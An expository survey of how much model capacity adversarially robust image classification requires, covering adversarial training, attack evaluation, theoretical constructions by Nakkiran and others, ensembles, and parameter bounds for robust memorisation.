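# How much model capacity adversarially robust classification needs, and whether ensembles can supply it

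## Robust classification, capacity and ensembles defined

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly to cause a mistake. Ordinary neural networks lack this ability. A network that labels 95% of test photographs correctly can fail on nearly all of them after changes too small for a person to notice. Despite thousands of papers on the problem, even the best defended networks still make several times as many errors on altered images as on unaltered ones. One explanation is that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification does, either more parameters or capacity of some other kind. If so, combining several models into an ensemble is an obvious way to add it, though the ensemble may be no harder to fool than its members.

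### Standard error and robust error

Write x for an input, which is a list of numbers, and y for its correct label. A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to every input. Its standard error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

standard error = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over examples, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. On a test set, the expression is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

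The perturbation set of x contains the altered versions of x that an adversary may present. In most work it contains every point within a distance ε of x. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the list; the ℓ2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance, is the main alternative. Robust error counts an input as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one point of its perturbation set:

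robust error = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, robust error is never lower than standard error. The maximum over δ makes the problem hard. If we replace it with an average over random δ, the formula measures resistance to random noise. Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that networks learn this resistance easily in practice.

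CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. A photograph of a frog from this collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. At ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary may independently move every number up or down by as many as 8 levels. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Even if only whole-number levels are allowed, each value has up to 17 options, which gives roughly 10^3780 possible images. All of them still look like the same frog, and the classifier must label every one "frog".

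Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced the public leaderboard *RobustBench* in a paper of the same name. They adopted 8/255 as the fixed budget for CIFAR-10 because the true label should not change within it. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 98 leaderboard models at this setting and found an average standard accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model had 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so its robust error was nearly four times its standard error. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the unaltered images.

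### Adversarial training

Most of the defences that have held up are variants of adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters and S for the allowed perturbations. L is the loss, a smooth substitute for the count of errors. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

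The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps, starting from a random point near x:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each, with ε set to 8 levels. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

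The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at these images and adjusts θ to lower the loss. This gradient ignores how the worst perturbation shifts as θ changes, which Danskin's theorem justifies if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. The inner search also adds computation, with seven-step PGD requiring seven extra gradient calculations per update.

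Theorists usually study robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), an idealised version of adversarial training that picks the model in a class with the lowest robust error on the training set. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, because it replaces the error with a loss and the true maximum with a local search.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Measuring robust error runs into the same maximum. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so no practical method can be expected to do it for large ones. Evaluators run an attack instead and count the inputs that survive. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed one proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the looser the bound. (Certification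 methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound.)

Mądry and colleagues give a stark example. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured the percentage of test images that it labelled correctly at ε = 8/255:

| Training data | Unaltered images | One-step FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM perturbations | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
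| PGD perturbations | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network had no resistance to a more thorough search for adversarial perturbations, although testing it with FGSM alone would have made the problem look solved. It had overfitted to the narrow family of perturbations that one-step attacks produce, so much that it classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

PGD can fail too, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns almost all probability to the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by multiplying its output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. On a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and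 colleagues (2019), a gradient attack using the cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly labelled, while the same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores left 41.16%. This is an instance of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the local gradient does not point usefully towards the nearest ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking as one of the most common reasons why a defence first looks effective and is later broken.

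Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the scale-free loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. For 48 of 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. A model released by Mądry and colleagues had a smaller drop, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Newer work still shows a gap between PGD and AutoAttack results. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a fast training method reached 51.31% robust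 accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack suits deterministic classifiers with useful gradients. Random choices inside the classifier, or an optimisation loop at prediction time, can make AutoAttack fail without making the classifier more robust. Such defences, and many ensembles, need adaptive evaluation, which uses attacks designed for the specific defence. RobustBench accepts adaptive results alongside its default AutoAttack scores.

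### Measures of capacity

Capacity is the richness of the set of functions in a model class, and researchers measure it in several ways. The simplest measure is the number of adjustable parameters, W. Another is width, the number of units in each layer, or of filters in a convolutional network. Doubling every layer's width roughly quadruples W, because the number of connections between two layers is the product of their widths.

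The VC dimension instead measures capacity by the labellings a class of classifiers can produce. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can split any three points that do not lie on one line in every possible way, but they cannot do this for any set of four points. For example, no line separates two diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other two.

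Parameter count does not determine VC dimension. The rule "positive if sin(ax) > 0" has one parameter, a, and an infinite VC dimension. In ordinary networks the two are more closely related. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. With W parameters in L layers, the largest attainable VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Depth therefore matters as well as parameter count. For a million parameters, the upper bound is ten times as high with 50 layers as with 5.

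Unlike the other measures, the Lipschitz constant describes a single function rather than a class of functions. If a score function g has Lipschitz constant K, its value changes by at most Kε when the input moves by ε. If a classifier labels x by the sign of g(x), then |g(x)| > Kε guarantees that the label is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. K means little without the size of the scores, since multiplying g by 1,000 multiplies K by 1,000 and changes no label. Capping K shrinks the set of available functions, whereas adding parameters enlarges it.

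Finally, running time is the amount of computation a classifier needs for one prediction, and Nakkiran uses it as a measure of complexity. A lookup table with a million entries has a million parameters but answers in one step, while a small network applied in a loop has few parameters but a long running time. So "robustness needs more capacity" can be true for one measure of capacity and false for another, and a theorem about VC dimension does not by itself determine how many weights a network needs.

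### Three ways to combine models

An ensemble combines several separately parameterised models, called its members. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) sets out two common rules. Averaging takes the mean of the members' score vectors and returns the label with the highest mean. Majority vote returns the label that more than half of the members choose, and rejects the input if there is no such label. Under a third rule, random choice, the ensemble draws one member for each prediction with fixed probabilities. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) specifies that the draw must not depend on the input.

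The rules can give different answers from the same outputs. Suppose there are two possible labels and three members assign the correct one probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is about 0.42, so averaging picks the wrong label. The first member's confident error outweighs the other two members' weak preference for the correct label. Majority vote picks the correct label by two to one, and following one member chosen uniformly at random is right two times in three.

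An averaging ensemble is a deterministic classifier, so the formula for robust error applies to it unchanged. The formula also applies to majority vote if a rejection counts as an error. If the ensemble instead draws a member at random, the adversary chooses a single δ before the draw to maximise the probability of drawing a member that mislabels x + δ. That probability cannot exceed the weighted share of members that mislabel x + δ for at least one δ in the perturbation set, so a random ensemble's robust error is never higher than that of its worst member. Averaging has no such guarantee, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs two linear classifiers in the plane whose average has a higher robust error than either of them.

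An ensemble of M equally sized networks has M times the parameters of one network, and all of them must be stored even if each prediction uses one network chosen at random. Random choice takes only the computation of a single network per prediction, while averaging or voting takes M times as much.

### Points, squares and three hypotheses

Mądry and colleagues illustrate why robustness should take more capacity with two classes of points in the plane that a straight line separates. Each point's ℓ∞ perturbation set is a square around it. The line cuts through some of these squares, and the parts on the wrong side are adversarial examples. A boundary that keeps each square entirely on the correct side has to bend, which takes more capacity than a straight line.

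An example with three points shows this. Two positive points lie at (0, 0.1) and (4, 0.1), with a negative point between them at (2, −0.1). The horizontal axis separates the two classes. With ε = 0.5, each point becomes a square one unit wide. The squares do not touch, so a robust classifier exists, with a boundary that passes over the middle square and under the outer two. No straight line can do this, because any line with both outer squares on one side also has on that side the same-sized square halfway between them, centred at (2, 0.1), which overlaps the negative square. With ε = 0.05, the horizontal axis would already be robust. The extra complexity therefore depends on how the data lie relative to ε, and a two-dimensional example cannot show how they lie in 3,072 dimensions.

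No classifier, whatever its capacity, can be both accurate and robust if the perturbation sets of different classes overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) checked four image datasets and found the classes separated by far more than the usual ε. It also proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever such separation holds for the whole distribution. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that human vision is further evidence that such a classifier exists, since people label these images correctly even after small perturbations. Neither argument limits how large the classifier has to be or how hard it is to find.

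Granting that robust classifiers exist, Nakkiran distinguishes three hypotheses about why current methods fail to produce good ones:

- **More examples.** Learning a robust classifier takes more training data than learning a standard one. Schmidt and colleagues proposed this in 2018, after observing that adversarial loss grows more than standard loss between training data and new data.
- **More computation to learn.** The data may suffice, but finding the robust classifier takes too long for any practical algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues proposed this, also in 2018, and gave an example that rests on cryptographic assumptions.
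- **A more complex classifier.** Every robust classifier for the task lies outside the class of simple models that suffices for standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues supported this with experiments on larger networks, and Nakkiran constructed tasks for which it provably holds.

The hypotheses about examples and computation concern learning, while the one about complexity concerns only the task. If a model class contains no robust classifier, no amount of data or training time will help. The explanations can still overlap, since Nakkiran counts it as a failure of both computation and complexity if the usual training algorithm finds only simple networks even when the class contains complex robust ones. An ensemble whose members all learn from the same training set adds parameters but no examples, so it addresses the complexity hypothesis far more directly than the one about examples.

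## Tasks where only a complex classifier is robust

A single suitable task is enough to prove that the complexity hypothesis can hold. Nakkiran found two tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate and withstand random noise, but only a more complex classifier can be adversarially robust. In the first, "simple" means linear, and the robust classifier is only slightly more complex. In the second, "simple" means running in less than exponential time.

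### A hundred thousand weak clues

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has n coordinates, each of which independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single coordinate predicts y barely better than chance, but their sum is very informative. The sum classifier outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise.

When n = 100,000, each product y·x_i averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so their sum averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 316. (Nakkiran's text gives the average of each product as 0.01, an error that affects only the constants.) The sum classifier is wrong when this sum falls below zero, which is more than six standard deviations below the mean and happens for about one input in eight billion.

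Random noise barely affects the classifier. If every coordinate moves by a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2, the moves mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only from 316 to 329 and the error rate stays below one in a billion. An adversary with the same limit of ε = 1/2 moves every coordinate against the label. The total then drops by 50,000, from about 2,000 to about −48,000, and the classifier gets practically every input wrong. Even ε = 0.03 would be enough to make it misclassify nearly all inputs.

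Other weights do not rescue a linear classifier. It computes the score Σ w_i x_i and answers with its sign. The worst perturbation shifts each coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, so the classifier is right under attack only if

y · Σ w_i x_i > ε · Σ |w_i|

The left side averages at most 0.02 · Σ|w_i|. With ε = 1/2, the right side is 25 times that bound. If all the weights are positive, the condition means that the coordinates matching the label must carry more than three quarters of the total weight. For the sum classifier, more than 75,000 coordinates must match, but typically only about 51,000 do. Putting all the weight on one coordinate keeps a linear classifier's robust error equal to its standard error of 49%, because a shift of 1/2 cannot change the sign of ±1. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a positive constant, however large n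 is.

Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding the coordinates fixes this. A +1 that the adversary has lowered to 0.5 rounds back to +1, so the perturbation disappears and the robust error falls to one in eight billion. This works for any ε below 1. Rounding takes one nonlinear step per coordinate, which no choice of linear weights can reproduce.

### The trade-off among simple classifiers

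Linear classifiers for this task also have to trade accuracy for robustness. Nakkiran proves this for those that add up a chosen subset of the coordinates, which means that every weight is 0 or 1. For each ε above the average of 0.02 and below 1, there is a positive constant γ, the same for all n, such that every classifier of this kind satisfies

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

The proof bounds standard error and robust accuracy by exponentials in k, the number of coordinates the classifier uses. The standard error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k coordinates are wrong. The robust accuracy is at most e^(−ck), where c depends only on ε, because the probability that an overwhelming majority of the coordinates match falls exponentially as k grows. Robust accuracy is therefore at most the standard error raised to some fixed power γ, which proves the theorem.

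At ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, and a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most just under 48%. Actual robust accuracy is far below this bound. Using nine coordinates instead of one raises standard accuracy from 51% to 52.5% but cuts robust accuracy from 51% to 10%. Rounding removes the trade-off entirely, so it comes from the restriction to linear classifiers and not from the data. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off in real networks may have a similar origin.

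### An exponential gap

Rounding is a rather cheap form of complexity, as Nakkiran concedes, and one might hope that a little pre-processing always turns a standard classifier into a robust one. The other construction rules this out. Draw a string z of n random bits and let the label be g(z), where g is hard on average: no program within a given time limit predicts g(z) noticeably better than guessing. The input is

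x = (ε · g(z), z)

The extra first coordinate is 0 for one label and ε for the other, so a standard classifier can read the label from it without error. But the adversary can set this coordinate to 0 on every input without exceeding the budget, leaving only z to determine the label. For ε below 1/2, a robust classifier can still recover z by rounding, and must then compute g(z).

No fast program can have a robust error noticeably below one half. If one did, we could predict g(z) quickly by putting a 0 in front of z, which gives exactly the input that the adversary would present, and running the program on the result. This would contradict the assumption that there is no fast way to predict g.

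The size of the gap depends on how hard g can be. There are 2^(2^n) functions from n bits to one bit, far more than there are short programs, so a function picked at random almost certainly takes exponential time to predict. Time here must include the program's size, because otherwise a program could look up every answer in a stored table, which for n = 100 would have about 10^30 entries. With such a function as g, the standard classifier still reads one number, but every robust classifier needs time exponential in n, and the proof uses no unproved assumption.

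Nakkiran's full version avoids a coordinate that openly leaks the label, which would look contrived. Each number in the input, taken alone, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the information lies in the gaps between paired numbers. The gap is 2ε · g(z) in n pairs and 0.5 · z_i in n others. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can close the label gaps of 0.2 by moving both numbers in each pair by 0.1, but it cannot close the gaps of 0.5. The n copies of the label gap also make the simple classifier resistant to random noise.

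Nakkiran notes that a random g is unlikely to occur in nature. A more realistic g would be hard only for neural networks of some particular size. Networks of that size would fail, although larger ones might succeed.

### When the data force the trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already given a task with a similar trade-off but a different cause. Its first feature equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these features is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average matches y more than 99% of the time.

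An adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The adversary can change the first feature by at most 0.06, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard error s has robust accuracy of at most 19s. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound holds because an attack can give an input the weak features of the other class. If the attacked input's first feature is right, no classifier can distinguish it from an unaltered input of the other class whose first feature is wrong. Trusting the first feature therefore gets the attacked input right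 and the unaltered one wrong. The factor is 19 because first features are right 19 times as often as they are wrong.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers every classifier. More capacity cannot help, because the attacked features no longer contain information about the label. In Nakkiran's task, by contrast, ε = 1/2 is too small to turn a −1 into a +1, so rounding recovers the original values.

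Image datasets look more like Nakkiran's task in this respect. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* replies to Tsipras and colleagues that the two classes in their task overlap, whereas the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm (with pixel values from 0 to 1), nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. The robust classifier in the paper's existence proof measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class, which requires knowing every such image.

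Morris and colleagues prove a more precise result for two classes with smoothly varying densities. If the choice of classifier is unrestricted, the most robust classifier's decision boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary that minimises standard error, or within a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. For small ε, robustness therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. The constants depend on the data and typically grow with the dimension, so the theorem does not provide a numerical bound for images.

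Human vision also serves as evidence that an image classifier can be both accurate and robust, but Tsipras and colleagues question that evidence. People score below neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that robustness is possible at human accuracy, which may be lower than that of the best standard networks.

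### Classifiers that do not exist and classifiers that nobody can find

In Nakkiran's exponential example, every robust classifier is too slow to use. Under the hypothesis about computation, a fast and compact robust classifier exists, but no practical algorithm can find it.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, built a task in which a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to find. The two classes differ only within a hidden low-dimensional subspace, where each class concentrates on its own set of narrow bands. The bands are arranged so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments match those of Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify robustly, and a learner with unlimited computation could find a robust classifier from a number of examples proportional to the dimension. The hardness proof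 covers algorithms that learn only by requesting approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent in effect does, and shows that they need exponentially many requests. Standard classification remains easy because an extra coordinate reveals the label.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption. They also noticed a case missing from the earlier analysis, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Nakkiran's exponential example is one such case.

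Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, a paper that absorbed Nakkiran's note, give matching examples of both obstacles. They use an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some of its bits change. An input consists of one bit that reveals the label, followed by an encoded message. The message contains a random string z and one further bit, which equals g(z) for one class and its opposite for the other. The adversary erases the revealing bit. What remains depends on g:

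- If g is hard on average, decoding recovers z, but no efficient classifier can check the final bit against g(z). No efficient robust classifier exists.
- If g is a pseudorandom function, a short secret key makes it easy to compute, and without the key it looks random. A small program containing the key is robust even when the adversary flips an eighth of the bits. A learner who sees only examples cannot find such a program in polynomial time, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and almost all of cryptography depends on them.

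A larger network would not help with the pseudorandom function, since the robust program is already small and the missing ingredient is the key.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural tasks hide keys in this way. They prove a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, yields one-way functions and therefore a form of encryption. It would surprise them if classifying images produced new cryptography, so they lean towards the view that efficient robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found and that researchers don't yet have the right algorithm. Their definition of hardness is demanding, because it requires a single efficient adversary that defeats every efficient learner. They also treat any polynomial running time as efficient, so a robust classifier a thousand times larger than today's networks would still count as efficient,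 and their result is compatible with the hypothesis that present networks are too small.

A recent theorem shows how much the hard examples depend on unusual data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) assumes Gaussian inputs and compares its learner with functions for which, at every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lies within r of the decision boundary. Its algorithm finds a classifier whose error on unperturbed inputs is within α of the best such function's, and at most a constant multiple of Kr of the inputs lies within r of the classifier's own boundary. When Kr is no larger than about α, the running time is d^(K²/α²) for dimension d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the known lower bound for learning these functions without any robustness requirement, so robustness adds almost nothing to the running time. The algorithm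 is still impractical, since K = 1 and α = 0.1 already give an exponent of about 100.

Without the Gaussian assumption, the same functions can take exponentially many examples to learn. Lange and colleagues show this by using the codewords of an error-correcting code as inputs, which lie so far apart that any labelling of them is robust. No theorem yet covers natural images, which are neither Gaussian nor codewords.

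### Does simplicity ever help?

These constructions prove only that tasks where robustness requires a complex classifier can exist. Nobody has identified a function like g in photographs, and a network with one hidden layer can do the rounding that linear classifiers cannot. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and added that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

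Extra complexity can also reduce robustness. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies data for which linear classifiers are robust. The fastest known learning method returns the sign of a polynomial instead of a linear classifier. This classifier is just as accurate, but a constant share of inputs may lie very close to its boundary. Lange and Vasilyan had to add robustness constraints and a smoothing step to fix this. A richer class can contain both robust and fragile classifiers, and the training method determines which kind is learned.

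Experiments on images give mixed evidence. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), making models more complex improved their robustness to PGD, FGSM and two other gradient attacks. Making models simpler could instead improve robustness to Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores. A gain that appears only under gradient attacks may be partly due to gradient masking.

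In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) report that classifiers with fewer output classes are harder to fool. They call these classifiers "simpler", which makes the result sound like the opposite of Nakkiran's thesis, but the term refers to the number of classes. They adversarially trained the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with between two and ten labels, merging the remaining classes into one called "other". They then tested every version on the same yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows a dog, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed that answer. Over 20 random class orderings, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels grew. Reducing the labels from ten to six helped little, but reducing them to four or two helped considerably. With ordinary training, more labels slightly improved standard accuracy.

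This is consistent with Nakkiran, who fixes the task and varies the classifier. Qian and colleagues keep the network almost unchanged and give it fewer distinctions to learn, which leaves more capacity for each one. One would expect their result if robust boundaries use up capacity.

Qian and colleagues also combined ten yes-or-no networks, one per class, and returned the class with the highest score. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 43.2% for a single ResNet-18 to 44.4% for the combination. For a smaller network under ℓ2 perturbations, it rose from 47.4% to 55.4%. The combined model has about ten times as many parameters, so only the task given to each member is simple. Qian and colleagues doubt that size explains the gain, because a single ResNet-50, a much deeper network, reached only 43.9%. They designed attacks for the combined model, but a gain of about one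 percentage point under PGD is smaller than the overestimates of robust accuracy that AutoAttack later exposed in many defences.

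## How many parameters a robust network needs

Nakkiran's constructions prove that robustness can require a more complex classifier, but they give no parameter counts for neural networks. Later theorems show that the number of parameters a network needs to be robust on its training examples grows at most polynomially with the number of examples and the input dimension. If the network has to be robust on new examples as well, the number can grow exponentially with the dimension.

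### Robust memorisation

A network memorises a training set if it outputs the right label at every training point. It robustly memorises the set if it also outputs that label everywhere within ε of the point. The difficulty depends on how close the classes are to each other, so Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, state their results in terms of a ratio:

ρ = ε / (half the smallest distance between training points with different labels)

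At ρ = 0 this is ordinary memorisation. At ρ = 1 the balls around the closest pair of differently labelled points touch, so no continuous function can give each ball its own label. Only the ratio matters, because if we double ε and every coordinate of the data, halving the network's first-layer weights keeps its outputs the same.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports the smallest distances for four image datasets in the ℓ∞ norm, which give these ratios:

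| Training set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, including two copies of one picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning. A single close pair determines ρ for the whole dataset, so most images have more room around them than the ratio suggests.

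Ordinary memorisation needs only about √N parameters for any N points, ignoring logarithmic factors and the weights that connect the input, and no ReLU network can do it with substantially fewer. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √N is about 224. The number can be this low only because the parameters are very precise. Fifty thousand arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain 50,000 bits of information, so each of 224 parameters would have to store more than 200 bits. With ordinary 32-bit parameters, a network would need at least 1,563 of them.

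### What robustness adds on the training set

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about Nd parameters suffice for robust memorisation when ρ is below 1/2, where d is the input dimension. They also proved that some datasets require at least a constant times √(Nd) parameters. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, Nd is about 154 million and √(Nd) is about 12,400. Li and colleagues did not specify how large ρ must be for the lower bound to hold. Kim and colleagues proved the lower bound for ρ of at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10, so their result covers only perturbations that nearly reach the other class.

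Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) studied width instead of the total number of parameters in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*. A width of d + 6 is enough for every ρ below 1. Their network has on the order of Nd layers, or 150 million for CIFAR-10, so the result proves that such a network exists but does not offer a practical design. For networks of width k less than d, the achievable ρ shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/k). It therefore falls as the dataset grows if the width is fixed, but can stay constant if the width grows in proportion to log N.

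The constants in these results matter a great deal. At ρ = 0.001, Egosi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a width of 28 is enough for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions. Their impossibility result applies only when ρ exceeds 4,832 · N^(−2/k), where k is the width. At width 12, which is enough for ordinary memorisation with about √N parameters, the impossibility result rules out nothing until N passes 10^22.

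Kim and colleagues cover the whole range of ρ. Up to logarithmic factors, the following numbers of parameters suffice:

- **ρ up to 1/(5N√d):** √N, the same as without robustness. For CIFAR-10 this range ends at about 7 × 10^−8.
- **ρ from there to 1/(5√d):** N · d^(1/4) · √ρ, which rises from about √N to about N. For CIFAR-10 this range ends at 0.0036.
- **ρ above 1/(5√d):** N · d² · ρ⁴, which rises from about N to about Nd².

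The result for the middle range falls short of full robustness because the network may misclassify part of each ball. That part can be made arbitrarily small but need not be empty. A random perturbation would almost never land in it, but an adversary could search for it. The errors arise because a ReLU network's output is continuous, and Kim and colleagues remove them by adding threshold units, whose output can jump.

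The third expression exceeds Li and colleagues' Nd when ρ is large, but the two are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, while Kim and colleagues count every entry in every weight matrix.

All three of Kim and colleagues' constructions use the first hidden layer to project the data onto fewer dimensions. An orthogonal projection from d to m dimensions can preserve roughly a fraction √(m/d) of the distance between any two training points, but it leaves the radius of the balls around them unchanged. The balls stay apart as long as ρ is at most 0.4 · √(m/d), so m has to be proportional to ρ²d. When ρ is tiny, an m proportional to log N is enough. The network can then divide the projected space into a grid, number the cells and memorise a label for each occupied cell, which takes only about √N parameters.

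### Why the first layer has to be wide

Some datasets force any network to have a first hidden layer of this width. Kim and colleagues prove that for every N and d there is a dataset on which the number of units m in this layer must satisfy

m ≥ ρ² · min(N − 1, d)

For N = d + 1, the dataset consists of the origin, which has one label, and d points with the other label, each at distance 1 from the origin along a different axis. The smallest distance between the classes is 1, so the radius of each ball is ρ/2.

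The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows. If Wx = Wx′ for two inputs x and x′, every later layer receives the same values for both, so the network gives them the same output. Robust memorisation therefore requires Wx ≠ Wx′ whenever x lies in the ball around an axis point and x′ in the ball around the origin. The differences x − x′ fill a ball of radius ρ around the axis point, and none of them may lie in the null space of W, the set of vectors that W sends to zero. So the null space must be at least ρ away from every axis point.

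A large null space must pass close to at least one axis point. Its dimension is at least d − m. If we project the d axis points onto it, the squared lengths of the projections add up to its dimension, so at least one of them is (d − m)/d or more. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from that axis point to the null space is at most m/d. Since ρ cannot exceed this distance, ρ² ≤ m/d, or m ≥ ρ²d. With three dimensions and one unit, for example, the null space is a plane that passes within 0.577 of some axis point, so ρ cannot exceed 0.577.

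If N is larger than d + 1, the extra points go further out along the first axis and change nothing. If it is smaller, the dataset uses only N − 1 of the axis points. For N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the minimum is d, and the bounds come to:

| ρ | Units needed in the first hidden layer | Weights entering those units | N · d² · ρ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 31 | 95,000 | 4.7 × 10^7 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2.4 million | 2.9 × 10^10 |
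| 0.9 | about 2,488 | 7.6 million | 3.1 × 10^11 |

The required width is therefore known up to logarithmic factors whenever N exceeds d, but the total number of parameters is not. At ρ = 0.5, the number of parameters known to be sufficient is more than 10,000 times the number known to be necessary, even before including the factors the formula omits.

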